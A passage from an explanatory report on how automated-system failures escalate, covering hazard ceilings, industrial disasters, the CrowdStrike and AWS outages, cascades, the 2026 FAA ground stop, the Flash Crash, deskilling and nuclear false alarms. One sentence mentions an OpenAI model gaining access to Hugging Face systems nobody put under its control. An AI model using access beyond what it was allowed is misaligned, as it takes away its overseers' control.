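### A machine releases only the hazard it controls

A failed machine can generally release only the hazard it controls, such as the speed of an aircraft, the water behind a dam or the gas in a tank. The size of that hazard limits how many people the failure could kill, however likely the failure is. A 737 MAX carries around 200 people, so one aircraft could kill thousands only by hitting a crowded building or releasing another hazard on the ground.

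Most failures stay far below their ceiling. For a sudden release, a simple formula shows why:

deaths = people within reach × share who do not escape in time × share of those who die

The amount of energy or poison released determines how far the harm reaches and how deadly it is. The number of people within reach depends on the site's location and the time of day, and the share who escape depends on how much warning they get. When the harm comes from the loss of a service, such as electricity, repair time also matters because people keep dying until the service returns.

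The failure of an automatic filling system at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, in December 2005 shows how much the number of people nearby matters. A gauge stuck while a pipeline was filling a tank with petrol, and a separate switch that should have stopped the flow when the tank was full was not working. Petrol overflowed for more than 20 minutes and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded at about 6 a.m. on a Sunday, when few people were nearby. The explosion injured 43 people and wrecked nearby offices, but nobody died. The damage came to nearly £1 billion, or more than $1.5 billion at the time, which makes Buncefield a severe incident by cost alone.

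The other failure was at Taum Sauk, a hydroelectric plant in Missouri that pumps water up to a hilltop reservoir and lets it run down to generate power. The reservoir's water gauges had come loose and were reading too low, so the pumps kept running. Backup sensors should have stopped the pumps, but workers had set them higher than the lowest part of the wall. Water spilled over the wall and washed part of it away, and about 5 million cubic metres rushed down the hillside in less than half an hour. The flood swept away the home of a state park superintendent and his family, who all survived. It also destroyed the park's campground, which was empty in December but could have held hundreds of people in July.

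Two older disasters show what can happen when a similar site holds more chemicals or water and has more people nearby. In December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly poisonous chemical, escaped at night from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. Hundreds of thousands of people lived within reach of the gas, and many were asleep. The state government confirmed 3,787 deaths, while other estimates exceed 15,000. In August 1975, the Banqiao dam and dozens of smaller dams in central China collapsed after a typhoon brought extreme rain. About 26,000 people drowned, and one widely cited estimate that includes deaths from hunger and disease is 171,000.

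| Event | What escaped or stopped | Deaths | Cost | Degree of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX crashes, 2018–19 | control of two aircraft | 346 | $18.6 billion for Boeing | automated system |
| North American blackout, 2003 | electricity for 50 million people | about 90 in New York City | $4 billion to $10 billion in the US | automated alarms with human controllers |
| Buncefield, 2005 | over 250,000 litres of petrol | 0 | nearly £1 billion | automated system |
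| Taum Sauk, 2005 | 5 million cubic metres of water | 0 | about $490 million to rebuild | automated system |
| Bhopal, 1984 | 40 tonnes of poison | 3,787 to over 15,000 | $470 million settlement | largely manual plant |
| Banqiao and other dams, 1975 | about 600 million cubic metres from Banqiao alone | 26,000 to 171,000 | – | none; extreme rainfall |

The disasters at Bhopal and Banqiao show how large a hazard some sites contain, although neither was a failure of automatic control. At Bhopal, water entered a storage tank and started a runaway reaction while several safety devices were out of service. Investigators still dispute how the water got in. A control system at such a site could in principle release a hazard of that size.

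In practice, a machine fault could cause a disaster like Banqiao or Bhopal only if several other conditions were also met. The Taum Sauk reservoir had no spillway, the overflow channel that carries surplus water safely past a dam, so too much pumping was enough to destroy the wall. Most large river dams do have spillways, and a gate that opened by mistake on a dry day would flood the area downstream but leave the dam standing. To repeat Banqiao, the gates would probably have to jam shut during an extreme flood. Repeating Bhopal would take a large store of poison close to dense housing, with several independent safeguards out of action on the same night. These combinations are unlikely, but neglect can disable several safeguards at once, as it did at Bhopal.

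The rule must also be applied carefully when machines are connected or numerous. A burning tank may set fire to its neighbour, so the hazard includes anything the first release can set off. If many machines share a fault, their hazards must be added together. AI agents are the hardest case, because an agent may gain access to systems that nobody put under its control, as the OpenAI model did at Hugging Face.

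### A bad update to five million cars

Cars are a useful test because each one poses a small hazard, but there are many of them. Suppose a manufacturer sends 5 million cars a faulty update that disrupts all their steering or brakes at the same moment. If 10 percent are on the road, that is 500,000 cars. If 5 percent of those crash, there are 25,000 crashes, and if 1 percent of the crashes kill one person each, 250 people die.

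Two of these percentages have some basis. American drivers spend about an hour a day at the wheel, so on average roughly 4 percent of cars are moving at any time, and 10 percent is reasonable for a busy hour. US police record about 6 million crashes a year, of which a little under 1 percent are fatal. The share of cars that would crash is a guess, since it depends on what the fault does. A car that loses power and rolls to a stop is much less dangerous than one that turns sharply at speed.

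The result changes a great deal with the inputs:

| Scenario | Cars on the road | Share that crash | Share of crashes that kill | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild fault at night | 2 percent | 1 percent | 0.5 percent | 5 |
| Starting case | 10 percent | 5 percent | 1 percent | 250 |
| More dangerous fault | 10 percent | 20 percent | 1 percent | 1,000 |
| Severe fault at rush hour | 20 percent | 20 percent | 2 percent | 4,000 |

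The starting case is a severe incident, with about as many deaths as two ordinary days on roads in the United States. A major disaster would require a fault about four times as dangerous, which is conceivable. The calculation may also underestimate deaths. Twenty-five thousand crashes within a few minutes would be more than American police record on a normal day, so ambulances would reach many victims late and a larger share would die.

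But this estimate depends mostly on the assumption that all the cars fail at the same moment. Manufacturers can release an update to a small group of cars first, and owners install it at different times, usually while the car is parked. If the fault appeared as soon as each car drove off, the manufacturer would stop the update after the first few crashes, much as the 737 MAX was grounded after its second crash. For millions of moving cars to fail together, the fault would have to stay hidden until something triggered it in all of them, such as a particular date or a message from the manufacturer's server. Such a delay is realistic, since the Microsoft defect of 2026 stayed hidden for more than three months.

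Even in the extreme case, where all 5 million cars are on the road and every one crashes, 50,000 people would die if 1 percent of the crashes were fatal. That is far fewer than a global catastrophe would kill.

### Deaths from lost services

A machine that supplies electricity or water protects people from dangers they would otherwise face every day, such as heat, thirst and untreated illness. When the service stops, those dangers return slowly, and the number of deaths depends on how long the repair takes.

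Hurricane Maria, which hit Puerto Rico in September 2017, shows how large that toll can become. The government at first counted 64 deaths. Researchers at George Washington University later estimated 2,975 excess deaths by February 2018, and the government adopted their figure. A household survey by Nishant Kishore and colleagues, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2018, gave a higher but much less certain estimate of 4,645 by the end of 2017, with a range from 793 to 8,498. The average household in the survey went 84 days without electricity. Families attributed about a third of the deaths to delayed or interrupted medical care.

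Maria also destroyed roads, homes and water supplies, so the power cut caused only some of the deaths. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* comes closer to isolating the effect of losing electricity. It compared Florida nursing-home residents who lost power after Hurricane Irma, also in 2017, with those who didn't. Those who lost power were about 25 percent more likely to die within a week and about 10 percent more likely within 30 days. But nursing-home residents are much frailer than most people, so these percentages don't apply to a whole population.

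The blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal gives evidence of how many people a power failure can kill without a storm. It lasted about 10 hours in mild weather, and authorities reported eight deaths. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain over that day and the next two, with a plausible range from 28 to 300, and found no clear increase in Portugal. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) had earlier estimated 147 excess deaths in Spain, but its range included zero.

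Over the full week, the increase in deaths in Spain was no longer distinguishable from normal variation. Konstantinoudis and Riou suggest that some very frail people may have died only a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. The extra days also add random variation that could hide a real increase. The 2003 New York blackout is therefore stronger evidence than the 2025 Spanish one that a short blackout kills people who would otherwise have lived much longer.

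These events can be roughly compared by deaths per million people per day. New York had 90 deaths, or about 11 per million residents, in an outage that lasted a little over a day. Puerto Rico had about 11 per million per day, based on the estimate of 2,975 deaths and an average of 84 days without power. The close match is partly luck, since Puerto Rico's figure includes the effects of storm damage and New York's includes those of a hot August in a city of tall buildings. Spain had about 3.5 deaths per million in 10 hours.

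At 10 deaths per million people per day, 1,000 deaths would take 100 million person-days without electricity. A blackout affecting 50 million people would reach that total in two days, and one affecting 3 million people would reach it in about a month. But the death rate would change over time. It might fall after the frailest people had died, or rise sharply once hospitals ran out of generator fuel and towns ran out of clean water.

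### What would have to break for an outage to last months

Machine faults have caused blackouts as large as Maria's or larger, but none that lasted nearly as long. The 2003 blackout ended within four days in most places, and Spain had restored about 99 percent of demand by the next morning. Recovery was faster partly because protective devices automatically disconnect lines and power plants when current or voltage goes outside safe limits, before they suffer serious damage. These disconnections can spread a blackout, but they also let engineers restart the grid without rebuilding it. In Puerto Rico, the wind had knocked down poles and lines across the island.

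A machine fault would probably have to destroy equipment that is hard to replace to cause an outage lasting months. The usual concern is large transformers, which change the voltage between power plants, long-distance lines and cities. They can weigh hundreds of tonnes, manufacturers build many of them to order, and buyers may wait two years or more. Losing one or two seldom causes a long outage because utilities can reroute power or use a spare. The fault would have to ruin many transformers in the same region, despite protective devices that often work independently of the main control system.

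Control signals can do physical damage. In a 2007 test called Aurora, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory repeatedly disconnected a diesel generator and reconnected it out of step with the grid until the generator shook itself apart. The test shows that deliberate signals can destroy one generator, but it gives little evidence about whether an accidental fault could do the same at dozens of sites.

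Damage to software alone would be easier to overcome if people could still work the equipment by hand. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, they also disabled parts of the control system. Crews drove to the substations, closed the switches manually and restored power within hours. A utility that had removed its manual controls, or no longer had enough staff who could use them, would take longer.

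A city district can lose power for weeks without a storm or an attack. In 1998, the four main cables supplying the centre of Auckland, New Zealand, failed one after another, and the district had little or no normal supply for about five weeks. Most residents and office workers could move elsewhere, but that would be much harder for a whole region of several million people.

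## How does a small fault become a large failure?

Most machine faults do little harm because something contains them quickly. The failures described so far began with equally ordinary faults, such as one bad sensor or a stalled alarm program. A fault can grow because many machines share it, because automatic systems react badly to one another, because each failed part overloads others, or because it does its damage before anyone can step in. Engineers have barriers against all of these, but every barrier has known weaknesses.

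### Backups that share a weakness

Suppose a chemical plant has two pumps, either of which can cool a reactor, and each fails to start once in every 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, meaning that a fault in one pump doesn't make a fault in the other more likely, both pumps fail once in a million attempts (1/1,000 × 1/1,000).

Real backups are rarely independent. The two pumps may draw power from the same cable, or the same technician may have fitted the same wrong seal to both. The simplest way to allow for this is the beta-factor model, which the nuclear engineer Karl Fleming proposed in the 1970s. It divides each pump's failures into those that affect it alone and those that disable every pump at once. If q is the chance that one pump fails, and β (beta) is the fraction of its failures that are shared, then:

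chance that both fail = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

If q is 1 in 1,000 and β is 5 percent, shared failures disable both pumps 50 times in a million attempts. Independent failures add about one more, for a total of 51. The table gives the results for other values of β and for a plant with three pumps.

| Share of failures in common (β) | Two pumps both fail, per million attempts | Three pumps all fail, per million attempts |
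|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1 percent | 11 | 10 |
| 5 percent | 51 | 50 |
| 10 percent | 101 | 100 |

A third pump makes the plant a thousand times safer if the pumps share no failures, but makes almost no difference if 5 percent of their failures are shared. In the second case, the operator would do better to spend the money on a separate power cable. Engineers often estimate the shared fraction, β, at between 1 and 10 percent for hardware. They rely largely on judgement because shared failures are too rare to count at a single site, so the resulting safety estimate is no more reliable than that judgement.

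For identical software, β can approach 100 percent. On its first flight in June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 carried two navigation computers running the same program. A number derived from the rocket's sideways speed was too large for the space programmers had set aside for it, so the backup computer shut down. The main computer did the same less than a tenth of a second later. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. Nobody was hurt, and the usual estimate of the loss is about $370 million.

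A backup built differently from the main system can help keep a small fault from becoming a large failure, but the two may still fail together. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students write the same program separately and ran every version on a million test inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, partly because different students made similar mistakes on the hard parts of the problem.

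### CrowdStrike's missing value

A shared fault does more damage when one supplier can send it to millions of machines. CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, runs in the core of Windows and checks for signs of an attack. The company frequently sends it small files of detection rules. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the July 2024 crash to one of these files.

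In February 2024, a new version of Falcon introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but the code that supplied data to compare with those fields provided only 20 values. Nobody noticed for five months because the test rules and the first rules sent to customers accepted anything in the 21st field, so Falcon never looked up the missing value.

On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a rule that required a specific entry in that field. A checking program approved the rule because its engineers had also assumed that Falcon would receive 21 values. When a computer applied the rule, Falcon tried to read a 21st value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

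Falcon loads early when a computer starts so that it can catch malicious programs that also load early. The affected computers therefore crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers crashed before they could download the correction, and technicians had to delete the file by hand. Ten days later, about 99 percent of the usual number of Windows machines were online.

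Falcon also contains AI models, but the faulty rules were separate from them, according to CrowdStrike. This was a failure of ordinary software.

CrowdStrike had tested the rule type, but it sent the new rules to all its customers at once instead of using a staged release, in which a small group of machines receives an update first. If it had started with 1 percent of the 8.5 million computers that crashed, about 85,000 would have failed. The crashes came almost immediately, so staff would probably have stopped the release before it reached the rest. The company now sends new rules to progressively larger groups, waits between groups, and lets customers choose when to accept the rules.

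When security software is released in stages, the machines updated last stay exposed to new attacks for longer. Staged release also catches only faults that appear during the waiting period. Microsoft's gateway defect went unnoticed through a staged release because it caused trouble only under unusually heavy load.

### Automatic systems that react to each other

In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found two Amazon sellers asking millions of dollars for a textbook about flies. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other's software charged about 1.27 times the first seller's price. Either rule would have been harmless against a seller who set prices by hand, but together they raised both prices by about 27 percent each round, and the more expensive copy passed $23 million before a person stepped in.

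AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* attributes the AWS outage of October 2025 to a similar interaction. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through the Domain Name System (DNS), which converts a name into the numerical addresses of servers. AWS adds and removes servers so often that it automated the address changes. A planning program produced lists of addresses, and an updating program put them into effect. AWS ran three copies of the updating program in separate locations so that the work could continue if one location failed.

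Late on 19 October, Pacific time, two of the updaters interfered with each other:

1. One updater confirmed that its list was newer than the list in use and began to apply it, but ran into unusual delays.
2. Meanwhile, the planner produced many newer lists, and another updater applied the newest.
3. The delayed updater, whose check was now out of date, replaced the newest list with its old one.
4. The faster updater, which was clearing away very old lists, deleted the list that had just come into use.

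DynamoDB's address record for northern Virginia was empty, so programs could not find the database. The deletion also prevented every updater from applying a new list, so engineers had to repair the records by hand. They finished at 2:25 a.m., more than two and a half hours after the fault appeared.

The outage then continued for nearly 12 more hours, about four-fifths of its total length. A system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost regular contact with many of them and tried to reconnect to them all at once. So many requests queued up that they expired before the system could complete them, and it put them back in the queue. AWS had no procedure for this. Engineers eventually cut the incoming work and restarted selected machines.

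Automatic health checks then tested new servers before their network connections were ready, recorded them as faulty and took working equipment out of service. Engineers restored that equipment by switching off the automatic removal. AWS's support website also blocked customers, because it was designed to handle an account system that stopped responding, but not one that returned invalid data.

Every machine involved ran as programmed, yet the effects reached well beyond Amazon. The messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

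A limit on how much an automatic system can change before it must stop can help keep a small fault from growing. AWS said it would cap the capacity that one load balancer, a machine that distributes traffic among servers, can remove after failed health checks. It also switched off the address updaters worldwide until engineers could correct them. But when many servers really have failed, a cap slows their removal.

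### How cascades grow

A cascade is a failure that spreads because each failed part overloads or disables others. Let R be the average number of further failures that each failure causes. One initial failure causes R more on average, those cause R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the average total is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

The average total is 2 failures when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9 and 100 when R is 0.99. A small change in R therefore has a large effect on the total when R is close to 1. The formula no longer applies when R is 1 or more, and a cascade may then continue until there are no parts left to disable.

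Most cascades are much smaller than the average of 100 failures. If chance alone decides how many further failures each failure causes (a Poisson distribution), about two-thirds of cascades at R = 0.99 stop at five failures or fewer. A few enormous ones produce most of the total (a heavy-tailed pattern). This makes safety hard to judge from experience. Even at R = 0.99, three cascades in a row would all stop at five failures or fewer about 30 percent of the time, so an operator who has seen three faults stop early has only weak evidence that the next one will.

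R can also rise during a cascade. Suppose ten servers each run at 85 percent of capacity. If one fails, the other nine must run at 94 percent, which they can manage. If a second fails, the remaining eight would have to run at 106 percent, and all of them may fail. Microsoft's gateways were in a similar position before they failed in November 2026.

Spare capacity is the simplest barrier, but keeping machines idle is expensive. Operators can also drop part of the load on purpose. Power grids do this automatically, cutting off some districts within seconds so that the rest keep their supply. Operators can also divide a system into sections that can run separately, but the separation must work when it is needed, and Microsoft's failed to.

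### Networks that need each other

Cascades can also pass back and forth between different kinds of network. Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues modelled this arrangement in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (*Nature*, 2010), using a 2003 blackout in Italy as their example.

Their model has two networks of equal size, and each node (such as a power station or a computer) depends on one partner in the other network. The researchers disable some nodes at random in one network, which makes their partners fail too. Any node cut off from the largest surviving group in its own network then fails, which disables its partner, and the process repeats until no more nodes fail.

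The result depends on how many links each node has. If links are placed randomly and each node has four on average, a single network keeps a large connected group until 75 percent of its nodes are gone, and that group shrinks gradually. Two interdependent networks collapse when about 39 percent of the nodes in one of them are gone. Just before that point, about 31 percent of the nodes in each network still work. A slight further loss reduces that share to almost zero, so an operator watching the number of working nodes would have little warning.

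The model leaves out much of what protects real networks. Control centres have batteries and generators, and a computer can often draw power from more than one station. Roni Parshani, Buldyrev and Shlomo Havlin showed in another 2010 paper that the collapse becomes gradual when few enough nodes depend on the other network. In *Reducing cascading failure risk by increasing infrastructure network interdependence* (2017), Mert Korkali and colleagues used models closer to how electricity and control systems behave. In most of their cases, a stronger connection between the two systems made the grid safer, because better communication helped to contain a failure. The 2010 model establishes that mutual dependence can cause sudden collapse, but a grid operator cannot use it to work out how close a particular grid is to collapsing.

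City traffic can also fail when only some of the cars stall. In *Cyberphysical risks of hacked internet-connected vehicles* (2019), Skanda Vivek and colleagues simulated cars stalling at random in traffic and applied the results to the street map of Manhattan. They estimated that if 20 percent of cars stalled at rush hour, the streets would split into small, disconnected areas, and nobody could drive across the borough. If about 10 percent stalled, ambulances and fire engines would be seriously obstructed.

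The researchers were studying attacks, but cars that stall after a faulty update would block the same streets. A fault that brings cars safely to a halt could therefore still kill people who need an ambulance, a danger that the earlier calculation for five million cars left out. Vivek and colleagues suggested dividing connected cars among separate networks, so that no single break-in could reach enough of them to block the streets. Having cars from different manufacturers gives some of the same protection. If one company's cars make up 5 percent of the traffic, a fault in those cars alone would stall too few to reach either threshold.

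A mild version of this problem occurred in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights and the disruption spread to Waymo's driverless taxis, then to the remote staff who supervised them. The taxis could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked the staff for confirmation. So many requests arrived together that replies were slow, and stationary taxis added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service that evening.

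### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

The FAA ground stop was a cascade in a network that was partly old and partly new. The agency's contractor L3Harris was replacing copper telephone lines with fibre-optic cable and fitting routers, the devices that direct data through a network. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford described the sequence to a House subcommittee on 1 December, based on a preliminary analysis, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*:

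1. On 21 October, a technician tried to install a router at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas. He could not get it to work and suspended the job.
2. On 13 November he tried again. The main fibre line had a fault that he did not know about, which kept the router from configuring itself properly.
3. He forced the installation through, and the router sent a flood of signals over a backup copper line and into the wider network.

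Older equipment began receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and became unstable, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. The work in El Dorado also appeared to cause problems at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where technicians had replaced equipment about three weeks earlier.

By about 3:36 p.m. Eastern time, radio and radar signals were dropping in and out. The Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide ground* (2026) reports that the trouble reached 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights and at times affected both their main and backup lines. In the beta-factor model, this was a shared failure, because the backup lines gave little protection against a flood that could reach both.

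The FAA halted traffic in Chicago, then stopped departures nationwide at 3:54 p.m., according to The Korea Times' *US grounds flights nationwide after air traffic control communications outage* (2026). L3Harris blocked data from El Dorado and Amarillo, and technicians disabled a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers as a precaution. Departures resumed at 8:15 p.m.

About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the order came, and all landed safely, partly because the failure was incomplete. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds worked throughout, and controllers used them to guide the aircraft down, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. The order also stopped new flights from taking off, so the controllers' workload fell with each landing.

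Aircraft can also operate for a while without the ground network. Airliners carry their own navigation equipment, reserve fuel and a device that detects nearby aircraft directly and shows pilots how to avoid them. Many flights had time to divert. The analytics company Cirium counted 827 diversions, including 670 flights that returned to their departure airport, according to Afar's *FAA Issues Rare Nationwide Ground Stop*.

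The ground stop was a barrier, and it caused most of the event's estimated $1.9 billion cost to passengers. It was still worth it, because the alternative was to keep sending aircraft into airspace that controllers could not reliably see. It worked because aviation has a safe state, with every aircraft parked, that controllers could reach in a few hours even with damaged equipment. A power grid has no such state, because switching it off causes the blackout that operators are trying to prevent.

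The hearings did not settle who was responsible. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told a Senate subcommittee on 2 December that L3Harris had misconfigured the router and that network monitoring was inadequate. He also admitted that the government had not supervised the contractor enough, as ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports. His department asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris.

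L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which the recent change from copper to fibre had made worse (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). L3Harris said it had asked the router manufacturer to modify its software. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the manufacturer, said it had received no such request (Travel Noire, *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide*). Hewlett Packard Enterprise had earlier said of the routers, "They did not fail" (The Vanguard USA, *FAA Traces Nationwide Ground Stop to New Routers*).

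The official and corporate accounts are partly consistent, since an incompatibility may have been the hidden fault and the forced installation may have triggered it. But everyone who gave an account had a stake in the explanation. *What caused the national ground stop?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that on the evening of the failure, Duffy blamed "1980s little copper lines" and called for $50 billion to modernise the system. According to the later findings, the causes included newly fitted routers as well as old equipment that could not handle their traffic.

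Some inexpensive safeguards were also missing. The FAA usually did this kind of work at remote sites during the day, while it scheduled maintenance at major facilities for the night. MeriTalk reports that the FAA will reconsider this practice. The same flood at 3 a.m. would have affected far fewer flights. Technicians could also have tested the fibre line after the failed attempt in October, before trying again.

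### Damage at machine speed

The controllers had minutes to respond on 13 November, and their response was enough, but some automatic systems leave people only seconds to act. The sociologist Charles Perrow used the term "tight coupling" for parts linked so closely that a fault spreads before anyone can step in.

The clearest example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within an hour. The two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published the main official account in a joint report that September.

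At 2:32 p.m., on a day when investors were already nervous, an investment firm started an automatic program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The contracts track the share prices of a group of large American companies. The program aimed to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded across the market in the previous minute, whatever the price. Its designers assumed that heavy trading meant there were plenty of buyers.

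High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began passing them among themselves. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This raised the trading volume without adding real buyers, and the selling program sold faster because the volume had risen. As with the fly textbook, each program followed a reasonable rule that went wrong in combination with the others.

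At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9 percent. Some shares briefly traded for a cent and others for $100,000. At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned when trading resumed, and by about 3 p.m. most shares were back near their earlier prices. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at extreme prices.

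There is dispute over how much one selling program contributed to the Flash Crash. The exchange that handled the contracts objected that the program's orders were a small part of the trading and that the firm had a legitimate reason to sell. In 2015, American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, to mislead other traders, and said that he had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year to fraud and market manipulation. The crash was therefore partly misuse, but the feedback between automated programs was a failure that nobody intended. It caused no known deaths. Roughly $1 trillion in share value disappeared for a few minutes, but most of it came back, so the lasting loss was smaller.

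A trading halt works because it gives people time to check whether a price makes sense. American regulators extended the idea after 2010. Trading in a single share now pauses if its price moves too far too fast, and the whole market pauses for 15 minutes if a main index falls 7 percent before late afternoon. The market-wide halt took effect four times in March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic.

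Trading halts can also do harm. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges imposed nearly 1,300 separate halts, and traders struggled to value funds when they could not see prices for the shares those funds held. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and abandoned them within a week. Investors had rushed to sell before prices fell far enough to trigger a halt, which made a halt more likely.

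Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because it did not stop a software fault in time. In late July 2012, a technician updating the firm's eight trading servers missed one and left old code on it. On 1 August, new orders activated that code, and the server began buying and selling shares uncontrollably. The SEC found that Knight's staff made the problem worse during those 45 minutes. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code there as well. Another firm soon took Knight over.

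### Skills that fade with disuse

When every automatic barrier has failed, the last safeguard is usually a person who takes control. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation weakens that person's ability to do so. Operators who rarely control a process by hand lose skill. They also lose their sense of what the process is currently doing, which they need to choose the right action. And they take over when something is already wrong, so the task is harder than the one they used to do every day.

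Bainbridge cited earlier research showing that even a motivated person cannot keep watch effectively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens. A designer who automates a task and leaves people to monitor the machine has therefore given them a job they do badly, and has taken away the practice that would help them in an emergency.

The loss of Air France Flight 447 on 1 June 2009 fits her argument. Ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, as designed. One of the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and the crew never recognised what was happening. The aircraft, otherwise in working order, hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the crew had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable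 speed readings.

Experiments suggest that pilots retain some flying skills better than others. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. With the automation switched off, the pilots could still handle the controls and read the instruments fairly well. They had more trouble keeping track of their position, working out the next step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Practising only how to handle the controls would therefore leave out many of the skills that pilots lose.

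People who work with AI may also get worse at doing the same work without it. A study published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025 followed experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one growth of the kind that can become cancer in 28.4 percent of patients. Afterwards, when they worked without the AI, they found one in 22.4 percent. The study was not a randomised trial, so changes in workload or in the patients may explain some of the drop.

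Bainbridge recommended regular practice, either by hand on the real machine or in a simulator. This training is easiest to justify for a machine that often fails, but the operators of such a machine already get plenty of practice. The operators of a very reliable machine may go years without a real emergency, so she concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training.

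## Could a failed weapon or warning system cause mass death?

Nuclear weapons are the largest hazard that any machine helps to control. In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a full nuclear war between the United States and Russia would kill about 360 million people directly. Soot from burning cities would then block sunlight and ruin harvests, and more than 5 billion others could starve. Other researchers dispute how much soot would rise high enough to have this effect, but the estimated direct deaths alone are 36 times the threshold for a global catastrophe.

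Commanders depend on satellites, radars and computers to detect an attack, and a leader may have only minutes to fire back before the missiles arrive. A false warning could therefore lead a leader to start a nuclear war, believing that the other side had already started it. Analysts call this an inadvertent war.

### Test data on live screens, 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the American and Canadian headquarters that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet strike. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), as did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, without the president on board.

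The strike was a simulation that software for testing NORAD's computers had somehow fed into the live display. Engineers could never reproduce the exact fault. The test data ran for three minutes, and eight minutes after it first appeared, NORAD was confident that no attack was under way, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*.

According to Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, National Security Adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski heard by telephone of about 250 missiles and then of 2,200. Gates said Brzezinski was a minute away from calling President Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

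### A 46-cent chip, 1980

At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at SAC showed two missiles approaching from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. The duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft and told them to start their engines. SAC staff telephoned NORAD, whose sensors had detected no launch. The screen cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles, and a screen at the Pentagon showed 200 submarine-launched missiles.

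Senators Hart and Goldwater reported on the episode to the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). They found that every command post had judged the data false within minutes because the satellites and radars showed nothing, the pattern made no sense as an attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers.

The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip in equipment that formatted NORAD's messages. To check that the lines worked, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos. Three days later, NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault. The false warning recurred, and SAC sent its crews to their aircraft a second time. NORAD then removed the missile counts from its test messages.

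Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war. But officials from the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions", and that fixing the chip and the test procedures had cost more than $16 million.

A reconstruction by Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), a research website, supports some of that concern. The 3 June alert lasted 33 minutes, although the duty officers could see from the start that the sensors showed no attack. Twenty-four minutes in, an officer called a conference that brought in more senior commanders, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. Hart and Goldwater described the conference as a way of ending the incident. According to the reconstruction, that explanation is too generous, and officers kept following their checklists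 after they had judged that they should stop.

### Five missiles over the Soviet Union, 1983

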